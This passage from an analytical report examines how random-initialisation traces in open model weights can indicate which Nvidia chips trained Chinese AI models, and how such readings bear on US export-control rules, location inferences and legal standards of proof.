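The copying model behaved more like the original than an ordinary model would, but it scored as unrelated because it had started from fresh random weights. The score therefore reflects inherited weights rather than similar behaviour.

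Among public models, the official chat version of Llama-2-7B scored 0.995 against the original. Code Llama scored 0.336, still far above seven unrelated models of the same design, which scored below 0.001. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) also found that older fingerprints based on weights weakened clearly in some fine-tuned models, while its own method's scores stayed close to 1 in all of them. In these studies, long further training weakened fingerprints more than compression did.

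A fingerprint that survives accidental changes may not survive deliberate disguise by an opponent who knows how it works. When Thakur and Khoury rearranged a copied model without changing what it did, several older fingerprints weakened or failed. Their own score stayed the same, but they had designed it to withstand those rearrangements, and they name another kind of disguise that would defeat it on models of a less common design.

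The most durable fingerprints also tend to be coarse. *Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) compared more than 110 pairs of open models, using little more than the overall size of the weights in each layer. This was usually enough to tell whether two models of different sizes came from the same series. Such models can't have inherited weights from each other in any simple way, so the resemblance presumably comes from how their developer designs and trains them, and it contains no information about the order of random numbers.

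A chip reading needs finer detail, so these results don't transfer to it directly, but parts of it should still survive ordinary changes. The earlier calculation showed that the starting pattern stays recognisable even when weights are rounded so severely that only their signs remain. Merging two models that share a parent leaves a row intact if neither model had changed it. The last-digit differences that separate Nvidia chips from AMD ones are much more fragile.

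### Models with nothing to read

Analysts can't use the method on a model whose weights aren't public. The model's answers still contain some information about its origin. Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025) found in *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models* that they could tell which model had written a text, even when the models were trained on exactly the same data. A different random seed could be enough to make the models distinguishable. But this technique requires samples from known models for comparison, and it doesn't show what type of chip trained the model.

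An open model may also be made with software that lays out random numbers differently from PyTorch. Baidu, the Chinese search company, develops its ERNIE models with its own framework, PaddlePaddle. A search that assumes PyTorch's rule could find nothing in a model such as ERNIE-5.5, no matter which chips Baidu used. An analyst who knew PaddlePaddle's rule could add it to the search and might then find traces.

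The search can also produce a false negative, finding no Nvidia trace in a model that was initialised in PyTorch on an Nvidia chip. The seed may lie outside the range the analyst tried, training may have left too little of the starting values, or the analyst may have guessed wrongly how the developer divided the matrices.

Unemployment Labs found no Nvidia trace in Meituan's LongCat-2.0, which fits Meituan's account that it used other chips. The more often the method misses traces, the less this result supports that account.

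Suppose an analyst starts out thinking that there is a 50% chance that Nvidia chips initialised LongCat-2.0. Let d be the share of models initialised on Nvidia chips in which the search succeeds, and assume that it never finds an Nvidia trace in other models. After an empty search, the chance that the model started on Nvidia chips is:

(1 − d) ÷ (2 − d)

| Share of Nvidia-initialised models the search can read | Chance of Nvidia after an empty search |
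|---|---|
| 90% | 9% |
| 60% | 29% |
| 30% | 41% |
| 0% | 50% |

An empty search would be good evidence for Meituan's account if the method were very reliable, but it would hardly change the analyst's mind if the method could read only 30% of such models. The actual share it can read is unknown. It can't be estimated from the 24 models whose readings agreed with their developers' disclosures, because that count excludes any model without a reading. Unemployment Labs also says its results for five other Chinese companies cover "the newest models we could read", which implies that it tried some newer ones without success.

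Hugging Face found that Chinese developers increasingly use domestic chips, notably Huawei's Ascend series, alongside Nvidia's, so empty results will probably become more common for innocent reasons too.

### The effect of publishing the method

DePue's report describes the traces to look for, and the scripts published with it make checking easier. A developer can now test before release whether this method works on its model, but still can't test for unpublished methods that analysts develop later.

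Secrecy would have kept the method useful for longer, but it would also have left the public with another unsupported accusation, like the official's in February. Other researchers can check DePue's findings only because the method is public.

The harm will mostly be to future readings, and it will be uneven. A company with lawful chips has no reason to change anything, so its models should remain as readable as before, but a company with restricted chips now has a reason to make its next model unreadable. In the formula above, d could stay high for honest developers and drop towards zero for the ones investigators care about. A count of chip readings from 2027 could then show few models trained on Blackwell chips even if Chinese companies were training more of them than ever.

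### Could someone imitate a match?

A chip reading identifies how a set of numbers is arranged, and nothing physical ties those numbers to a particular chip. The rule behind the arrangement is public, and any computer can follow it. Different hardware can produce the same pattern even when nobody intends to deceive, as with the AMD chip that Owen describes as able to produce a Blackwell layout. Differences in the last digits make imitation harder but not impossible, because they also come from ordinary calculations.

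The risk of imitation depends on what a developer would gain from it. A Chinese company has no obvious reason to make its model look as if it was trained on a chip the company isn't allowed to buy. But it might want to make a Blackwell model look like a Hopper one, particularly if it owns legally bought H800s. From now on, a Blackwell reading will therefore deserve more trust than a Hopper reading. Imitation is unlikely to explain either reading in models released before the report, because hardly any developers would have expected an analyst to look for such traces.

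Someone could try to frame a developer by posting an altered copy of its model. Analysts can guard against this by using the file from the developer's own page and recording its hash, a short code that changes if the file changes.

A false Hopper reading also wouldn't survive an audit in which only Blackwell chips could reproduce the developer's checkpoints.

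## What a chip reading proves about training, location and law

A chip reading is evidence about the brief step in which a GPU fills a new model with random numbers. Whether a chip's export was legal depends on who shipped it, to whom and with what permission. To get from a reading to an export violation, an investigator has to infer that the same chips trained the model, then where they were, then whether anyone broke the rules in supplying them. Unemployment Labs makes only the first of these inferences, and says its findings don't establish where the chips were, how the developers got access to them or whether anyone violated export controls.

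### From starting values to training

Moving a model to other chips after initialisation is easy, even at the size of Kimi K3. Chow (2026), in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, puts K3 at 2.8 trillion weights. These would take up 5.6 terabytes in BF16, and companies routinely copy files of that size.

It is hard to see why a developer would initialise a model on Blackwell and then train it on Hopper. Training software normally creates each piece of a model on the GPU that will train it, so separating the two steps takes extra work. A developer with a handful of Blackwells might test its code on them before moving to a larger Hopper cluster, but engineers usually throw test runs away and start again. A company trying to hide its Blackwells would instead initialise on Hopper and train on Blackwell.

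A switch to different chips partway through training is more plausible. Pre-training takes months, and a developer may gain or lose access to chips during that time. V4-Flash is an example if Huawei's account of its training is right. After such a switch, the reading would still be correct, but "trained on Blackwell" would be only partly true, and the starting values can't show how much of the training ran on Blackwell.

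The readings for 24 models matched their developers' disclosures, which suggests that the two steps usually go together, but most of those developers could get chips easily. A company that obtains restricted chips in small batches, or rents them for a few weeks at a time, may move its models between chips more often.

Some press accounts skipped this step and wrote "trained", while Antipov distinguished initialisation from training. The official allegations have similarly become stronger. In July, Kratsios, the White House science adviser, used the phrase "likely to train its AI models", which could cover experiments and smaller models. *Kimi K3 under fire, Part 1* (Li, 2026) says the allegation is that K3 itself "was trained with restricted Nvidia GB300 chips".

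### From training to location

The allegations put DeepSeek's chips in Inner Mongolia and some of Moonshot's in Thailand. Kratsios didn't give a location for the GB300 servers that Moonshot had acquired, and K3's reading fits those servers and the chips in Thailand equally well. The B300 servers in the disputed rental documents were in Qingyang, a city in western China.

Chinese developers that can send their data abroad would save a great deal by training there. According to Stan, Bloomberg estimated that the Qingyang servers cost about four and a half times as much to rent as similar ones in the United States. But a foreign landlord can cut off a tenant, and a company worried about US pressure might pay extra for chips at home. Neither location is likely enough for an investigator to assume it without other evidence.

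### The export rules when these models were made

The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the export rules for chips. It first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, then tightened the limits a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Nvidia could legally sell the H800 to China until the second rule took effect, so DeepSeek could have bought the chips for V3 lawfully.

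Since November 2023, exporters have also needed a licence to send advanced chips to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, even if the chips are going to Singapore or Malaysia. In May 2025 the bureau announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from the last days of the Biden administration. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* explains that some companies may have thought this also suspended the older requirement. On 31 May 2026 the bureau said that the requirement still applied, although genuine data-centre operators could keep using chips they already had until further notice.

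By then DeepSeek had released V4, and Moonshot had probably begun training K3. In the bureau's view, if either company used Blackwells that a foreign subsidiary had bought, the seller needed a licence. The confusion would be a poor defence against a fine but a better one against a criminal charge, because a criminal charge requires proof of intent.

The rules for the H200 changed in January 2026. President Trump's decision in December to allow its sale to China came with a 25% fee for the US government, as the law firm Pillsbury describes. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) then replaced a presumption of denial, under which officials normally refuse a licence, with case-by-case review for chips below two limits:

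| | Limit | H200 | B200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total processing performance (TPP) | 21,000 | about 15,800 | about 36,000 |
| Memory bandwidth, gigabytes per second | 6,500 | 4,800 | about 8,000 |

TPP is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each value it processes. For the H200, this is about 989 × 16, or 15,800. The rule doesn't name Blackwell, but the B200 is well over both limits, so the presumption of denial still applies to it.

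Even for an H200, the exporter has to meet several conditions:

- total shipments of the chip to China can't exceed half of those to US customers;
- exports can't delay orders from US customers;
- an independent laboratory in the United States has to test the chips before they leave;
- the buyer has to screen its own customers, and the exporter has to list remote users from China and seven other places.

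The change covers only exports from the United States to users in China. Officials still presume denial for chips that reach China through a third country, and for sales to Chinese companies' data centres abroad.

Unemployment Labs notes that nobody has reported a US licence to export any of these Blackwell chips to China. The government could have granted one without anyone reporting it, because it keeps licence applications confidential, but doing so would have gone against its published policy.

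The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) held that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to the export regulations. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* traces this position to a 2009 opinion, which the bureau reaffirmed in 2014. Wiley concludes that a data centre abroad could therefore rent Chinese customers remote access to chips that nobody could have shipped to them without a licence.

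| Source of the Blackwells | Before 19 November 2026 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Shipped to China | Exporter needed a licence, normally refused | No change |
| Sold to a Chinese company's data centre abroad | Exporter needed a licence, normally refused | No change |
| Rented from another company's data centre abroad | Generally no licence for the rental | Licence needed above a threshold |

All six models with Blackwell readings came out before 19 November, so each reading is compatible with a lawful rental. But the bureau may disagree about some past arrangements. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) reports that the new rule makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data centres that served Chinese companies remotely.

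### The rule of 19 November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the new rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. The rule itself, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires a licence to export advanced chips if the exporter has "knowledge" that they are going to a data centre that will supply a significant volume of computing power to certain companies. These are companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

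A significant volume means more than 12 million TPP, or roughly 330 B200s. The rule counts linked sites together, so an operator can't avoid the limit by spreading a customer's work across them. The rule also applies if a data centre takes on a large Chinese customer after the chips have arrived. Operators that already had such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions".

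Officials will review these applications case by case, so the rule does not ban rentals outright. It also exempts the systems that online shops and social media companies use to recommend products and posts.

A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the final user is. US companies are exempt if the exporter files reports.

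The threshold is low enough to cover most frontier training. Unemployment Labs' best estimates for the five Blackwell training runs are all at least 500 chips, although its ranges for V4-Flash and MiniMax-M3 extend below 330. If a developer trains a similar model on rented chips from now on, its supplier will probably need a licence.

In US export law, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable, and officials can infer knowledge when a company deliberately avoids finding out. A published chip reading could therefore make it harder for an operator that rents thousands of GB200s to Moonshot to claim it had no idea they might be for training. But the reading alone doesn't identify the supplier.

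*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article from the research firm SemiAnalysis, relays reports that Nvidia has told its manufacturing partners to halt AI server shipments to four South-East Asian countries, and that data-centre operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips. It also points out that a gap remains, because Chinese companies can still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

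### Intelligence, trade and company records

A government would combine a chip reading with evidence about places, sellers and shipments. Intelligence can supply all of these, but the public usually sees only the conclusion. Kratsios's post, for example, gives a chip type and a country but no supplier, date or number of chips. Chow notes that Kratsios presented no evidence for another accusation, that Moonshot had trained K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Officials may have good sources that they can't reveal, but outsiders can't check them. The many news stories about the post all rely on Kratsios, so together they count as only one piece of evidence.

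Trade records are public and cover far more chips. According to Nanos and colleagues, the value of servers that China records as arriving from Taiwan is 75 times what Taiwan reports sending to China. Much of this gap arises because China records where a server was made, while Taiwan records where it shipped the server. A Taiwanese server that travels through Malaysia therefore appears only in the Chinese figures. The gap is evidence of indirect routes, which can be legal. The customs category also includes ordinary servers that don't need a licence.

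Nanos and colleagues answer this objection with prices. The figures for Indonesia and Malaysia imply an average of $350,000 to $450,000 per unit, far more than an ordinary server costs. Licensed H200s are a poor explanation because the January policy covers only exports from the United States. The prices are therefore fairly good evidence that restricted AI servers have reached China through these countries, but they don't show whether the servers contained Hopper or Blackwell chips.

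The article values the AI chips visible in the trade data at about $11 billion or more in 2026. It also estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing over 1.5 gigawatts in total have ended up in China. At 1.5 to 2 kilowatts per GPU, including the rest of the server and cooling, that would be 750,000 to a million chips. The larger estimate draws partly on private sources, and SemiAnalysis sells the underlying data. Even far fewer chips would be enough for the five Blackwell training runs, which together probably needed about 10,000. Trade data can therefore make smuggling a plausible source of a model's chips, but it doesn't link any particular shipment to a particular model.

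Company records can make that connection. The documents about Moonshot's B300 servers date the rental agreement to August 2026 and value it at 432 million yuan, about $65 million. The servers' owner, Lingmeixin, is a Beijing company whose website describes it as a drone distributor. It bought the servers from a company that mainly sells alcoholic drinks and borrowed 200 million yuan from a bank, using the servers and the Moonshot contract as collateral.

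These details are specific enough for investigators to follow up, but the documents don't show how the drinks company got the servers, and Bloomberg couldn't confirm whether anyone had a US licence. Moonshot says it has no business relationship with Lingmeixin and did not approve the financing. Lingmeixin had a motive to exaggerate, since a contract with a famous tenant would help it get a loan. But Moonshot's name disappeared from the records after Bloomberg asked about them, which is hard to explain if the contract was an ordinary mistake.

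The agreement also came too late to explain the part of K2.7-Code that reads as B200 or B300, because Moonshot had released that model by the end of July.

Seizures and prosecutions produce stronger evidence, because investigators can examine the chips and question the people who moved them. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a case involving at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, and that the authorities had seized more than $50 million in Nvidia products and cash. Those are Hopper chips, so the case doesn't support the Blackwell readings. The most useful witness for those readings would be someone who had worked in the data centre and could say which model ran there. The Information's account of smuggled Blackwells relied on six unnamed sources, who may be truthful but can't be cross-examined.

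### A worked example

An example with made-up numbers shows how much a Blackwell reading changes the likelihood of each claim. Suppose that, before testing a new Chinese model, an investigator thinks there is a 30% chance that a Blackwell initialised it. The method gives a Blackwell reading for 60% of models that started on Blackwells and, through error or unusual AMD chips, for 0.5% of those that didn't. Among 1,000 such models, 300 would have started on Blackwells and 180 of them would give the reading. Of the other 700, about 3.5 would give it too. After a positive reading, the chance that a Blackwell initialised the model is therefore:

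180 ÷ (180 + 3.5) = 98%

The later claims need further assumptions:

- If a model started on Blackwells, there is a 90% chance that Blackwells did most of its training. If it started on other chips, the chance is 2%.
- If Blackwells did most of the training, there is a 40% chance that they were in China.
- If they were in China, there is a 95% chance that someone broke US export rules to supply them. If they were abroad, the chance is 30%.

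| Claim | Before the reading | After the reading |
|---|---|---|
| Blackwells initialised the model | 30% | 98% |
| Blackwells did most of the training | 28% | 88% |
| They did it in China | 11% | 35% |
| Someone broke US export rules to supply them | 16% | 49% |

The reading roughly triples all four probabilities, but the last two remain below 50% because they depend on assumptions that the investigator can't test from the weights. A stronger match would barely raise them. Even if the investigator were certain that a Blackwell had initialised the model, the chance that training took place in China would rise only from 35% to 36%.

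Evidence about location raises these probabilities much more. Suppose the investigator finds shipping records that are three times as likely to exist if the model was trained on Blackwells in China as if it was not. The chance of training in China rises to 62%, and the chance of a violation to 68%.

A change in the law can matter as much. For a model trained after 19 November 2026, the investigator might raise the chance of a violation abroad from 30% to 70%, because large rentals then need a licence. With the original reading and no shipping records, the chance of a violation would be 71%.

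### Standards of proof

Licensing decisions have no fixed standard of proof. Officials judge the risk that a buyer will misuse or divert the chips, and where they presume denial, the applicant has to persuade them to approve the license. A chip reading could be enough for them to question an application to sell H200s to a company whose latest model appears to have begun training on Blackwells.

The bureau's main sanction against foreign companies is the Entity List, and exporters need a licence to supply companies on it. A committee of government departments can add a company if there is "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", that the company has acted, or is likely to act, against US national security or foreign policy interests. A reading from a public file is a specific fact that others can check, so it could contribute to such a decision, especially alongside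 intelligence about the supplier.

To impose a civil fine, the bureau has to show that a violation more likely than not occurred, but it usually doesn't have to prove that the company knew it was breaking the rules. The 68% in the example is over half, but it would not be enough because it is the chance that someone, somewhere, broke the rules. A civil case has to concern a particular company and a particular transaction.

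A criminal conviction, which carries up to 20 years in prison, requires proof beyond reasonable doubt that the defendant broke the rules wilfully. The defendant is often the exporter, who may never have seen the model. A developer can also break US law by buying or using chips that it knows someone exported illegally, but a chip reading doesn't show what its managers knew.

Prosecutors would first have to persuade a judge to admit the forensic evidence. To decide whether an expert's method is reliable, US federal courts consider whether others have tested it, how often it is wrong and whether specialists accept it. DePue's public code and the matches on physical chips would support admission. The lack of independent replication and the small number of Blackwell models with known hardware would count against it. An auditor who could repeat part of the training from the developer's records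 would have much stronger evidence.

It is unclear whether any authority has used weight forensics. The "technical indicators" that the official mentioned in February may not have involved weights. According to Unemployment Labs, officials published no technical evidence for their allegations about DeepSeek and Moonshot. An agency could have tested the models privately, since anyone can download the files and the developer would have no way of knowing.
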